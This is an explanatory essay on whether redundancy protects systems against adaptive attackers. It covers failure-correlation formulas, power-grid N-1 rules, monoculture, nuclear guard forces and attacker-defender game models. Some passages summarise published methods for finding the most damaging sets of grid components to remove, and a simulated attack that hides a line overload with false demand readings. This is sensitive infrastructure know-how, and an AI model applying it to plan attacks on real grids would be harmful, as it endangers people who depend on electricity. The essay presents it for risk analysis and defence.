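# Does redundancy protect against an intelligent adversary?

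## What redundancy is and what it assumes about failure

Redundancy means giving a system more parts, paths or capacity than it needs in normal service, so that service continues when some of them fail. A hospital keeps a generator for power cuts, and a city draws its electricity over more lines than it ordinarily needs. How much the extra parts help depends on how they fail, and above all on whether they fail together. Engineers developed the usual calculations of this benefit for equipment that wears out or breaks by accident. Engineers and security researchers disagree about how far those calculations hold when somebody is trying to bring the system down.

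### Two pumps and the independent calculation

Suppose a cellar that floods in heavy rain has two pumps, and either one alone can keep it dry. Reliability engineers call this a 1-out-of-2 system, because it works if at least one of its two parts does. Each pump has a probability of 0.01 of failing in a given storm.

Two failures are independent when learning that one part has failed does not change the estimate for the other. In that case the chance of losing both pumps is the product of the separate chances:

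0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The cellar now floods in one storm out of 10,000 instead of one in 100. Under the same assumptions, a third pump reduces that to one in a million. Each extra pump costs about as much as the last and cuts the risk by another factor of 100, so a builder can make a very reliable system from mediocre parts.

Sometimes the assumption is close to true. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, cite the Internet's 13 root name servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns web names into numerical addresses. In principle any one of the 13 is enough. Local accidents, such as a fire at one site and a disk failure at another, have no common cause, and the chance that they disable all 13 is small enough to ignore.

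The two pumps are worse off because they share a cellar and an electricity supply, so a power cut during the storm stops both. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, the loss of several redundant parts at once through one cause or shared weakness.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to allow for shared causes is the beta-factor model. It splits each part's failures into two kinds. A fraction β (beta) comes from causes that disable both parts, and the rest strikes each part separately. If p is the probability that a given part fails, then

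P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second applies the earlier independent calculation to the remaining failures. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, roughly eleven times the 0.0001 expected under full independence, even though nine in ten failures are still separate.

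A third pump now barely lowers the risk. The chance that all three fail separately drops to 0.009³, which is less than one in a million, but the chance of a shared failure stays at 0.001. However many identical pumps the owner buys, the risk never falls below βp. To get lower, the owner has to reduce the shared causes.

The model is crude in this basic form, because a shared cause always disables every copy. The value of β comes from records of past failures or from expert judgement, and a value estimated from records of accidents doesn't account for deliberate attacks.

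### A general formula for two backups

A more general formula shows where the dependence comes from. Littlewood and Strigini apply it to a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for attacks, but it holds for any two backups A and B:

P(A and B both fail) = Σ P(x) θA(x) θB(x) = QA·QB + cov(θA, θB)

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is one condition that the backups may face, described in full detail: a storm with a power cut, say, or one particular attack.
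- P(x) is the probability that x is the condition that occurs. The sign Σ means a sum over all possible conditions.
- θA(x) is the probability that A fails when the condition is x, and θB(x) is the same for B.
- QA is the average of θA(x) over all conditions, each weighted by P(x). It is the failure rate that a tester would find for A alone. QB is the same for B.
- cov(θA, θB) is the covariance, Σ P(x)(θA(x) − QA)(θB(x) − QB). It is positive when the conditions that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative when A's bad conditions tend to be B's good ones.

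The formula rests on the simplifying assumption that A and B fail independently within a single, fully described condition x. Across conditions, their failures become dependent because both face the same x. Expanding the covariance gives Σ P(x)θA(x)θB(x) − QA·QB, and adding QA·QB to both sides gives the formula.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely conditions, and A and B each fail in exactly one. Then QA and QB are both 0.01, as with the pumps, and the covariance depends on whether A and B fail in the same condition. The last row of the table adds a pair of backups that fail at random, with the same probability of 0.01 in every condition.

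| Where the backups fail | QA·QB | Covariance | P(both fail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B in the same condition | 0.0001 | +0.0099 | 0.01 |
| A and B in different conditions | 0.0001 | −0.0001 | 0 |
| Either one at random, in any condition | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 |

The second backup is worthless in the first row and perfect in the second. A tester who examined A and B separately would find the same failure rate of 0.01 in all three cases. Any actual pair with one weak point each has a joint risk of either 0.01 or zero. Someone who didn't know where the weak points were might reason that they coincide with probability 1/100, which gives an expected joint risk of 0.0001, the same as if the failures were independent.

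Software engineers have tested the independence assumption by having separate teams write versions of the same program. If each version fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini judge such claims hard to justify and "rarely (if ever) correct". In experiments, real versions had strongly correlated failures, and in some cases the covariance was much larger than the product of the two failure probabilities, QA·QB. The pairs were still much more reliable, on average, than single versions. Littlewood and Strigini attribute part of the problem to the word "independent". People spoke of independent teams building independent versions and hoped for independent failures, but only independence of failures has a statistical definition.

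The formula gives a reason for the correlation. Some inputs are harder than others for any programmer. If two teams work in much the same way, θA and θB are nearly the same function, so their covariance is close to the variance of either one, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. Two backups of the same kind that face the same circumstances should therefore fail together more often than the independent calculation predicts. To reduce these joint failures, a designer has to make the backups' weak points differ.

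A condition can also raise the risk to many components without breaking any of them. *Identifying and Controlling Risky Contingencies of Transmission Systems* (Bienstock, Harnett and colleagues, 2015) quotes the official report on the North American blackout of 14 August 2003. After several hot days around Cleveland and Akron, air conditioners were drawing heavily on the area's limited supply of reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that supports voltage. Bienstock and colleagues say the heat contributed to the blackout but did not cause it. In the formula, the heat is a value of x at which θ rises for many components at once.

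### The N-1 criterion in power grids

Power companies follow explicit rules about how much redundancy is enough. The basic rule, the N-1 criterion, is that a grid must keep working within its limits after losing any single major component. The term N-k means the loss of k components at or near the same time.

In North America the rule is part of TPL-001-5.1, *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, which took effect on 1 July 2023. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes this and the other mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. Each year, planners simulate a list of losses or reuse recent studies. After each loss, the grid must remain stable, without cascading outages, and equipment must stay within its ratings. If a simulation shows otherwise, the planner must produce a corrective plan, such as a new line or a change in operating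 procedures.

The list begins with the loss of a single generator, transmission circuit or transformer. It also includes some multiple losses. A short circuit may coincide with a breaker that sticks, or with the failure of a protection device that has no backup. Two circuits on the same towers may fail together. Two unrelated components may fail one after the other, with time for operators to adjust the system in between. Customers whom the failed component supplied may lose power in any of these cases. After the loss of a single generator, circuit or transformer, planners may not rely on cutting off anyone else, apart from limited exceptions that in the United States can never exceed 75 megawatts. They may rely on cutting off other customers after many of the multiple losses.

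The list excludes what NERC calls extreme events. These include severe weather, wildfires, the shutdown of nuclear plants because of a problem with similarly designed plants, "a successful cyber attack", and the loss of a second component before operators have adjusted the system to the loss of the first. Planners must study the worst extreme events, and if a study shows a cascade, they must evaluate ways to make the event less likely or less harmful. The standard does not require them to carry out those measures.

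A successor, TPL-001-6, reached its final ballot in July 2026, according to Coyne (2026) in *Standards Update*. It responds to a 2023 order from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) about inverter-based resources, which include solar farms and batteries. The New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026) describes that order as covering "all stages of interconnection, planning, and operations".

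The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires every transmission system operator, the company that runs a high-voltage grid, to keep a list of contingencies, or possible losses. The rest of the grid must stay within its operating limits after any one of them. The regulation sorts contingencies by cause. An ordinary contingency is the loss of a single element. An exceptional contingency is the loss of several elements at once through a common cause. An out-of-range contingency is the loss of several at once without a common cause, or the loss of more generation than the reserves are meant to cover.

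ACER's *Methodology for coordinating operational security analysis* (2019), from the EU agency for energy regulators, specifies which failures belong in which category. Losing two overhead lines on one tower, or two cables in one trench, is an exceptional contingency, while losing two independent lines is out of range. The operator adds an exceptional contingency to its list when something such as location, weather or a generic malfunction makes it more likely, or when its consequences would be unacceptable and the cost of preventing them is in proportion to the risk.

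| Loss | North American planning standard | European operating rules |
|---|---|---|
| One line, transformer or generator | The grid must survive it | Ordinary: on the list as a rule |
| Two lines on the same towers | The grid must survive it, but planners may cut off some customers | Exceptional: on the list under certain conditions |
| Two unrelated lines, with time to adjust between them | The grid must survive it, but planners may cut off some customers | The second loss counts as a new ordinary contingency |
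| Two unrelated lines, with no time to adjust | Extreme event: planners only study it | Out of range: operators need not list it |

Both sets of rules follow the logic of the formula. They give weight to the joint loss of two components when a common cause makes the covariance high, and largely disregard it when the components are independent and the joint probability is a product of two small numbers. Deliberate attack fits this scheme badly. Wear and local accidents affect two lines at opposite ends of a region independently, so ACER classes their joint loss as out of range, but a single group of attackers could be the common cause of both failures. ACER does not list attack among the factors that raise the probability of a multiple loss. The European Commission covers it in a separate article, which requires each operator to keep a confidential security plan for major physical and cyber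 threats. The member state decides which scenarios the plan must cover.

### How long a grid stays exposed after a loss

After a first loss, the grid may no longer be able to survive a second, so operators switch lines and change the output of power stations until it can. The European Commission sets no fixed deadline for this, but operators must test the grid against their list at least every 15 minutes and restore the normal state "as soon as possible" after a disturbance. The depleted grid then becomes the new baseline for the N-1 criterion. The criterion does not bind operators while they are preparing and carrying out the remedy. It also does not bind them where the consequences would stay local, unless a member state decides otherwise.

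North America sets a maximum time for ending a breach, but only for the most dangerous limits. These are called interconnection reliability operating limits, and breaching one could set off instability or cascading outages over a wide area. NERC's *Transmission Operations* prohibits operators from exceeding such a limit continuously for longer than a period called Tv, which can be no more than 30 minutes under the definition in FERC's *Order Granting Clarification* (2008). FERC accepted that definition on the understanding that a breach is tolerable only for a limited time after a loss, while operators are working to end it. *Transmission Operations* also requires an assessment of the live grid at least every 30 minutes. Because operators can correct only what they can see, NERC requires the main control centre to have redundant and diversely routed data links, and to test them every 90 days.

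A grid that complies with every rule can therefore remain for up to half an hour in a state where one more loss would do serious damage. This is a reasonable risk if failures are accidental, because a particular line that fails at random once a year has about one chance in 17,500 of failing in any given half hour, but an attacker can choose to strike while the grid is in that state.

Planners cannot easily close the gap by extending the criterion to larger losses, because the number of combinations grows too fast. Bienstock and colleagues count 499,500 pairs in a grid of 1,000 components, about 166 million sets of three and more than 41 billion sets of four. Checking all of these would still miss some losses that happen without an adversary. Their slides report a remark that "N - 142 was observed" during Hurricane Sandy. Emadi, Clanin and colleagues argue in *An Efficient Computational Strategy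 for Cyber-Physical Contingency Analysis in Smart Grids* that planners need to consider the loss of several components because the possibility of cyber attack has made it more probable.

### Random failure and the adaptive attacker

Here, a failure is random if its cause is not aimed at the system's weaknesses. Rust, for example, is not aimed at the one condition in which both backups fail. P(x) then depends on the environment, and the owner can estimate it from experience. An adaptive attacker studies the system, chooses where and when to strike, and changes its plan as defences change. With such an attacker, P(x) depends on θA and θB, because the attacker will favour conditions in which both are high.

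Littlewood and Strigini disagree with security specialists who conclude that probability has no place in the analysis of deliberate attacks. They compare this view with an older claim that software failures were "systematic" and so beyond probability. They argue that "deliberate" describes how a failure comes about, and that the owner still does not know when the next successful attack will occur. The attacker is uncertain too, having incomplete knowledge of the system. A probability here expresses strength of belief and need not come from a long record of similar events. Littlewood and Strigini accept that attacks differ from accidents in some ways. Intruders who find a hole may use it intensively until somebody closes it, and statistical extrapolation is close to impossible for a one-off attack by a hostile government. Their argument supports applying the formula to attacks, but not with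 figures taken from accident records.

There are three main positions on how well redundancy protects against an adaptive attacker. The first is that it fails, because the attacker finds a weakness that all the copies share. The second is that it still helps, because each spare part adds to the effort, time and risk of a successful attack. The third is that protection comes from diversity (building the backups differently) and separation (keeping them apart in location, power supply, network or management), so that a single flaw or event cannot reach them all.

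## The case that an intelligent attacker defeats redundancy

The pessimistic position starts from the joint-failure formula, which averages over conditions, weighted by their likelihood. An attacker who wants both backups to fail will instead choose the condition in which joint failure is most likely.

### From the average to the worst case

If the attacker knows θA and θB and can bring about any condition, the sum in the formula becomes a maximum:

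P(both fail under attack) = max over x of θA(x) θB(x)

An average never exceeds the largest value averaged, so the attacker does at least as well as chance. The size of the attacker's advantage depends on the pair of backups. The table uses the earlier example with 100 equally likely conditions.

| Where the backups fail | Joint risk from accidents | Joint risk from an attacker who knows the weak points |
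|---|---|---|
| A and B in the same condition | 0.01 | 1 |
| A and B in different conditions | 0 | 0 |
| Either one at random, in any condition | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

If A and B share a weakness, an attacker turns a risk of 0.01 into a certainty. The second backup adds no protection, because the attack that defeats A also defeats B. In the other two cases, the attacker does no better than chance.

If an owner doesn't know whether two weak points coincide and puts the chance at one in 100, the expected joint risk from accidents is 0.0001, as before. The expected risk from an attacker who finds the weak points is 0.01, a hundred times higher, because the attacker succeeds whenever they coincide.

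Adding more identical copies may not help, especially with software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program that has failed once on a given input, in a given internal state, will fail every time that input and state recur, until someone removes the fault. Once the conditions are fully specified, the program's probability of failure is therefore either 0 or 1. Physical equipment is less uniform. If an attack destroys each pump independently with probability 0.9, it destroys both of two pumps with probability 0.81 and all 13 of 13 pumps with probability about 0.25, whereas an input that crashes one copy of a program crashes all 13 copies.

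### The 13 root name servers

The Internet's 13 root name servers are very safe against local accidents. Littlewood and Strigini ask how well the same servers would withstand an enemy, which depends largely on the kind of attack.

The 13 servers give strong protection against some attacks. They are at widely separated sites, so physically destroying all of them takes close to 13 times the effort of destroying one. Guessing their passwords also takes 13 times the effort if each server has a separate, well-chosen one.

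Other attacks cost far less. Attackers can hijack computers across the Internet and use them to overwhelm a server. Because the attackers are not paying for this capacity, an attack that disables one server has a good chance of disabling them all. If an attacker discovers a back door in software that all 13 servers run, entering the other 12 takes minimal extra effort. Littlewood and Strigini think the actual servers probably do run a variety of software. They add that a 2001 magazine article praised the servers' diversity and described their locations, but that software variety did not seem important to its author.

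There is also a kind of attack in which the extra servers do harm. An intruder may be able to corrupt one server in a way that subverts the whole set. The 13 servers then form what engineers call a series system, which fails as soon as any part of it fails. Suppose an intruder has a 0.01 chance of corrupting any given server, independently of the rest. The chance of corrupting at least one of the 13 is

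1 − 0.99¹³ ≈ 0.12

With a single server it would be 0.01, so the 12 additional servers have made the system about 12 times easier to subvert.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude from this that different threats call for different kinds of redundancy, not that redundancy is useless in security. Designers face the same difficulty without an attacker: error-correcting memory does not protect against application bugs, and a second processor does not help in a power cut. A pessimist can accept this and still point out that an adaptive attacker also chooses among the threats. If 13 sites make physical attack hard but a common flaw makes intrusion easy, the attacker will look for the flaw, and the 13 sites will add very little protection.

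### Geer on monoculture

Dan Geer, a computer security specialist, has applied this reasoning to whole societies. *CyberInsecurity* (2003), of which he was the principal author, warned that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems and so were vulnerable to the same viruses and worms at the same time. Security researchers call such wide use of one design, program or model a monoculture.

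A later example is Heartbleed, a coding error in widely used Internet software. In Lawfare's *Heartbleed as Metaphor*, Geer explains that the faulty line was easy to correct, but so many machines had the error that removing its effects from all of them would take a long time. Geer argues that only monocultures make Internet-scale failure possible, and that other failures are local. Geer also distinguishes accidents from attacks, writing that "errors are statistical while exploitation is not". An engineer can estimate how long a metal part will last before fatigue breaks it, but no comparable estimate exists for how long a program will last against people trying to break it.

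Owners may also underestimate how much their systems have in common. Geer (2013) argues in *Resolved* that complexity hides shared dependence. Long periods without a disaster then look like evidence of safety and encourage people to depend on the system still more. Geer also holds that nobody can design a network to resist both random and targeted faults. That claim draws on research about hubs (nodes with far more links than most others) and does not follow from the joint-failure formula.

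Geer takes the argument furthest in *A Rubicon*. Geer regards redundancy as the straightforward remedy for failures caused by the slow wear of mechanical parts, but says it increases the risk when failures come from "sentient opponents", because it replicates the vulnerability. When one failure sets off others in a cascade, Geer says redundancy stops the cascade if it began with a random fault but worsens it if an opponent started it.

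The formula supports only part of this. If the attacker wants to stop a service that runs as long as one copy works, adding an identical copy leaves the worst case unchanged. Redundancy adds to the risk when the attacker needs only one copy. A company that keeps a confidential file on five servers gives a thief five places to steal it from. Redundancy can also add to the risk if people rely on the extra protection and become careless.

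### Sagan on nuclear guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States put more guards on its nuclear facilities, and experts urged Congress to add still more. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could reduce security. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* lists Sagan's three mechanisms: common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

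Common-mode errors include cases where an added part creates a new way for the whole system to fail. In a guard force, that part could be an insider, a guard who works for the attackers. An insider knows the routines and has the trust of colleagues, so having many honest guards may not help much. If each guard has a 0.001 chance of being an insider, the chance of at least one insider is about 0.01 in a force of 10 and about 0.05 in a force of 50. The same arithmetic applies to the root server that subverts the others.

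Social shirking means each guard makes less effort because others are also on watch. This raises every guard's chance of missing an intruder at the same time. Overcompensation means the people in charge feel safer and accept risks they would otherwise have avoided.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simplified security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. Because the simulation was built on Sagan's hypotheses, it can show that the mechanisms would have the effect he describes, but not how strong they are at a real plant.

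In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn describes other ways expansion could weaken a guard force. For example, guards may stop feeling like valued members of a team. Bunn cites interviews with guards as some evidence of such effects at US commercial nuclear plants after 2001. But Bunn also points out, and Sagan acknowledges, that the whole argument shows only that planners need to think carefully about the number of guards, not that adding more would bring no substantial benefit.

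### Too many combinations to check

A power grid can be vulnerable to losing a combination of components even when no single component is flawed. The N-1 criterion covers the loss of only one component, so an attacker who can disable several will look for a combination that nobody has checked.

A grid of 1,000 components already has too many combinations to check, and the number grows steeply with the size of the grid. For 10,000 components, Bienstock and colleagues count 49,995,000 pairs and 166,616,670,000 sets of three. At a hundredth of a second per case, a computer would need nearly six days to check the pairs and about 53 years to check the sets of three. The planner also has a harder task than the attacker, because ruling out a successful attack requires showing that every combination within the attacker's reach is safe, while the attacker needs to find only one that is not.

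An attacker who tried combinations blindly would face the same enormous numbers, so the pessimistic case depends on there being a better way to search.

### Searching for the worst set

Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan complicated activities, have developed such searches as a tool for defence. They treat an attack as a game with two moves. The attacker moves first and removes some components. The operator then runs what is left as well as possible. Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2004), in *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat*, express this as

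max over x in X of [ min over y in Y(x) of c·y ]

- x is the attack plan, a list with a 1 for each component that the attacker removes and a 0 for each of the others.
- X is the set of plans that the attacker has the resources to carry out.
- y is the operator's response: how much each power station produces, how the power flows, and which customers lose supply.
- Y(x) is the set of responses that remain physically possible after attack x.
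- c·y is the cost of the response, which consists mostly of a penalty for cutting off customers.

The inner part finds the operator's best response to a given attack, and the outer part finds the attack that does serious damage even after the best response. This accounts for all of the grid's spare capacity, because the operator can use all of it.

The search alternates between the attacker and the operator. The computer first calculates how power flows through the undamaged grid and gives each component a value based on that flow. It selects the most valuable set of components that the attacker has the resources to attack, and calculates how well the operator could run the grid without them. It then revises the values and selects a different set, recording the most damaging set so far. The hardest problems took about 200 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time.

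Salmeron and colleagues tested attack plans on a fictitious grid with a demand of 2,850 megawatts. The most damaging plan they report for six attackers cut off 1,373 megawatts, or 48% of demand. They also tested a grid made of two copies of the first, joined by three connections. Doubling both the grid and the number of attackers usually less than doubled the damage, possibly because the two halves could support each other. But the damage more than doubled when there were very few attackers (four on the double grid, compared with two on the single one), apparently because all four could concentrate on the weak points of one half.

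The method is a heuristic, a procedure that usually finds a good answer but not necessarily the best one, so there may be worse attacks than those it finds. It covers only physical attacks and leaves out any cascade immediately afterwards. Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2009), in *Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids*, extended the approach to larger grids. Sundar, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Credible Interdiction for Transmission Systems*, developed a method guaranteed to find the worst set, but only within a simplified model of power flow. They note that many of the worst sets are unlikely to fail at the same time, and they add restrictions, such as requiring all the lost lines to lie within a certain distance of each other.

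Bienstock and colleagues model an adversary who makes lines worse at carrying power, by any amount within a fixed total, instead of removing them. This avoids having to check combinations of lines one by one, and an early version took about an hour for grids with thousands of lines. The most damaging plans concentrated on a handful of lines but also used a significant part of the total on many others, so a list of the few most important lines would miss that part of the damage.

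### Defending against an attacker who adapts

In *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006) show why it can be a mistake to protect the components that the worst attack would hit. They add a third move at the beginning, in which the defender protects some components before the attacker chooses again. On a test grid with 48 nodes, the attacker could strike four lines and the defender could protect eight.

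| Defence | Cost of the worst remaining attack, per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $915,023 |
| Protect all four lines in the original worst attack, then choose the other four as well as possible | $538,192 |
| Choose all eight lines together | $421,028 |

The best defence protected only two of the four lines targeted in the original attack. The attacker did not strike the other two because, after the other changes, attacking a different set of lines did more damage. Protecting all four, with the same total number of protected lines, would have led to 28% more damage.

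Brown and colleagues summarise one of their lessons as "Reliability is not the answer". Conventional reliability work backs up the components most likely to break, whereas they recommend protecting sets of components whose joint loss would do the most damage, even if those components rarely fail. They make an exception for some systems, such as supply chains, where a few alternative shipping routes may cost little and reduce vulnerability considerably.

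Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the grid and of how the operator will respond. They call this assumption strong but prudent, since an attacker who knows less cannot do more damage. Their figures are therefore an upper limit for an attacker with the given resources, and a real attack could do much less damage.

### A combined attack on N-1 secure grids

The N-1 criterion protects a grid against the loss of one component only if the operators know the grid's state. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Vulnerability of N-1 Secure Power Systems to Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, simulated what could happen when operators have false information. They used standard test grids with 14, 57 and 118 nodes. In each, the control centre set the output of power stations so that no single loss on its list would overload a line.

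The simulated attacker first sent the control centre false readings of demand, which led it to choose a pattern of output that would have been secure if the readings were true. The attacker then physically disabled one line and used more false readings to hide the resulting overload, so the operators did not correct it. Protective equipment could then disconnect the overloaded line and shift its power onto other lines.

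On the 14-node grid, a line with a limit of 60 megawatts carried 73, which is more than 120% of its limit, the level at which the model treats disconnection as certain. After this second line disconnected, two more exceeded their limits. The grid had spare capacity, but using it depended on a single estimate of demand, and the attacker exploited that dependence.

On the 57-node grid, the N-1 criterion stopped an older type of attack that was designed without it in mind. That attack brought one line to 137 megawatts, below the line's limit of 150. The new attack, which took the criterion into account, brought the same line to 179 megawatts.

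Zhou and colleagues model an attacker that cannot change the commands to power stations, but knows the grid's layout and electrical properties and can read and alter measurements throughout it. Even so, they describe the impact as "extremely limited" by how far the false readings can differ from the true ones. When demand on the 14-node grid was low, the targeted line exceeded its limit on average only when the readings could be wrong by more than 20%, and at 30% it still had not reached the point of disconnection. When demand was high, an error of 10% was enough to overload it.

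The attacker also needs time to calculate. Finding the best attack on the 118-node grid took almost a week of computing. Limiting the search to a shortlist of promising lines reduced this to about an hour and a half, still longer than the 15 minutes that Zhou and colleagues treat as the time frame of live operation. Faster computers would shorten the search, but real grids are much larger than 118 nodes.

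### Three conditions for defeating redundancy

To defeat redundancy in the way the pessimists describe, an attacker must find a weakness that the spare parts share, and must have the means and the time to exploit it before the owner notices or repairs it.

Whether backups share a weakness depends on the particular system. If two backups fail under different conditions, even a perfectly informed attacker has no shared weakness to exploit. Geer's argument about hidden dependence is a reason to doubt owners who say their backups share no weakness, but it does not prove them wrong.

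Finding the weakness may be easier than owners expect. Brown and colleagues had teams of military officers study real infrastructure using only public sources, and report that those sources often contained everything needed to plan a devastating attack. Many website owners had restricted access to potentially dangerous information, but exceptions were still common. A hidden flaw in software may take much longer to find, and the attacker cannot know in advance that there is one.

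Time can favour either side. Attackers could still use Heartbleed on many machines after its discovery because every affected machine had to be repaired. An owner who changes a system often enough can make the attacker's knowledge out of date, and in Lawfare's *Heartbleed as Metaphor* Geer recommends updating software faster than opponents can adapt their methods. A faster search for flaws, by a person or a machine, helps the attacker.

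The conditions combine by multiplication:

P(success) = P(shared weakness) × P(found, if it exists) × P(used in time, if found)

This probability applies to a single attacker who tries and has the means. If each factor is one in ten, the result is 0.001, ten times the 0.0001 calculated for two pumps that fail independently. To return to 0.0001, the owner would have to make one of the three conditions ten times less likely. Adding a third identical pump does not change any of them.

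## The case that spare parts still protect

People who defend redundancy argue from the attacker's limited money, time, skilled help and knowledge of the system. Attacking four separate copies costs more and takes longer than attacking one, and it gives the owner more chances to notice. MITRE's *MID-066*, guidance for device designers from an American non-profit research organisation, applies this reasoning to duplicate processors and memory chips whose outputs a device compares by vote. MITRE accepts that a motivated adversary could cause faults in all the duplicates at once, but judges this harder than attacking a design without duplicates.

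### A model with N copies

Suppose a service runs as long as one of its N copies works, and an attack on any copy succeeds with probability 0.5, independently of the others. Then

P(all N copies fall) = 0.5ᴺ

Two copies cut the attacker's chance of success from 50% to 25%, and four cut it to about 6%. If each attack also carries a 20% chance that the owner notices and stops the whole campaign, the attacker has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of getting through four attacks unnoticed, which lowers the overall chance of success to under 3%.

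An attacker who fails may try again, and how much that helps depends on whether the owner repairs fallen copies. Without repairs, the attacker can work through the copies one at a time, needing an average of two attempts for each, or eight for all four. If the owner restores every copy whenever an attempt fails, the attacker needs four successes in a row, which takes 30 attempts on average. With eight copies, the averages are 16 attempts without repairs and 510 with them.

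### The floor that a shared flaw sets

All of this assumes that the attacker has to defeat each copy separately. Let s be the probability that the attacker has found one flaw that opens them all. The chance of success becomes

P(all N copies fall) = s + (1 − s) × 0.5ᴺ

| Copies | s = 0 | s = 0.001 | s = 0.01 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 51% | 55% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 26% | 33% |
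| 4 | 6.3% | 6.3% | 7.2% | 16% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 10% |
| 16 | 0.002% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 10% |

As in the beta-factor model, the total risk cannot fall below the shared term, which here is s. When s is 0.1, the shared flaw accounts for most of the risk once there are four copies, and doubling them to eight only lowers the total from 16% to 10%. When s is 0.001, the flaw does not account for most of the risk until there are ten copies.

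Optimists and pessimists can both accept this formula, because they disagree about the size of s. If each of the pessimists' three conditions has a one-in-ten chance, s = 0.001, and an owner with two or three copies has good reason to buy more. For identical programs exposed to the Internet, s could be far higher. It also varies with the kind of attack, as the root name servers showed.

### When both sides choose where to spend

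A fixed success rate of 0.5 leaves out the adaptive attacker, who can move effort to wherever it does most good. Game theorists describe this as a set of simultaneous contests, in which each side divides a budget among several sites and the larger commitment wins each one. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, give a solution for games where one side must win every contest and the other needs only one. They have in mind a defender who must secure every weakness, but the mathematics is the same with the roles exchanged. If the attacker has to take all N copies,

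P(attacker succeeds) = A / (2 × N × D), as long as A is less than N × D

Here A is the attacker's budget and D is the defender's. Each side may spend more or less than its budget on a given occasion if it keeps to the budget on average. With equal budgets, the attacker's chance of success is 50% against one copy and 12.5% against four. The benefit grows more slowly than in the simple model, where every new copy halves the risk, but it is still substantial. The attacker needs four times the defender's budget to have even odds against four copies.

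The attacker's best strategy is to commit the same amount to every copy, while the defender's is to put everything into one copy chosen at random. This defence depends on keeping the choice secret, since an attacker who knew it could concentrate on that copy. The calculation also assumes that the copies are free and share no flaw.

*Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (Hausken, 2007) finds the same symmetry under a different rule, in which the larger commitment improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A defender who needs only one working component is in the same position as an attacker who needs only one broken one. Hausken assumes that components are independent and treats parts that depend heavily on each other as a single larger component, so copies that share a flaw would count as one.

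The advantage also disappears when an extra part gives the attacker another way in. *The Impact of Network Design Interventions on the Security of Interdependent Systems* (Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed, 2023) models an intruder who moves from one device to the next towards a critical target. Adding a parallel device, such as a second communication line, created another path to the target and in most cases raised the expected loss. A second sensor could lower the loss if the system compared its readings with those of the first, because the intruder then had to compromise both.

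### More copies or stronger ones

Money spent on extra copies can't also be spent on protecting the existing ones. Levitin and Hausken (2008), in *Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems*, analyse this choice as a game. The defender divides a budget between deploying extra elements and protecting elements, and the attacker spreads effort evenly over all the elements or a chosen subset.

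To see the trade-off, suppose the owner and the attacker each have 10 units to spend. Each copy costs the owner 1 unit, and the owner spends the rest protecting the copies equally. The attacker must destroy every copy, so it divides its 10 units equally among them. In the simplest version of Hausken's rule, the chance that a copy is destroyed is the attacker's spending on it divided by the total both sides spend on it.

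| Copies | Units left for protection | Chance that a given copy falls | Chance that all fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 53% | 53% |
| 3 | 7 | 59% | 20% |
| 5 | 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 8 | 2 | 83% | 23% |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The owner does best with five copies, which reduce the risk to a quarter of that with one well-protected copy. Beyond five, each new copy weakens the others by more than it adds. If the owner spent the entire budget on copies, it would buy ten, and all ten would be lost.

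Whether redundancy protects also depends on what the attacker knows and when they strike. *Intelligence and impact contests in systems with redundancy, false targets* adds decoys to the game and lets both sides spend on intelligence. An attacker who wins the intelligence contest ignores the decoys and destroys any unprotected element with negligible effort, so cheap, unguarded spares offer little protection against a well-informed attacker. Levitin and Hausken (2013), in *Parallel systems under two sequential attacks with contest intensity variation*, consider an attacker who can strike some of the elements first and keep resources for a second attack.

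Hausken summarises a 2006 model by Azaiez and the risk analyst Vicki Bier in which the defender cannot change the chance that an attack on a component succeeds, and instead tries to deter attacks by making them as expensive as possible. This is the optimists' argument in its purest form, because the defence works only through the attacker's budget.

### How much defence achieves against a targeting attacker

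It may seem obvious that defensive spending achieves less against an intelligent attacker than against chance. Bier and Gutfraind (2019), in *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, show that it can achieve more. They define the defensibility of a system as

D(a, b) = [V(a, b) − V(a, 0)] / U

- U is the value of the undamaged system.
- V(a, b) is the value that remains after a attacks when the defender has protected b sites.
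- V(a, 0) is the value that remains after the same number of attacks with no protection.

So defensibility is the share of the system's value that the defence saves. Bier and Gutfraind applied it to estimates of the property losses that terrorism might cause in ten American urban areas, which total $719 million a year. One area accounts for $413 million of this and the next for $115 million. They assumed that protection is perfect and that a targeting attacker sees it and strikes the most valuable unprotected area.

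With no protection, a single attack costs $413 million. Protecting the first area diverts the attacker to the second and cuts the loss to $115 million, saving 41% of the total value. A random attack would hit the protected area only one time in ten, so the same protection saves about 6% on average. Averaged over defences of one to ten areas, defensibility against one attack is 53% when the attacker chooses the target and under 9% when the attack is random.

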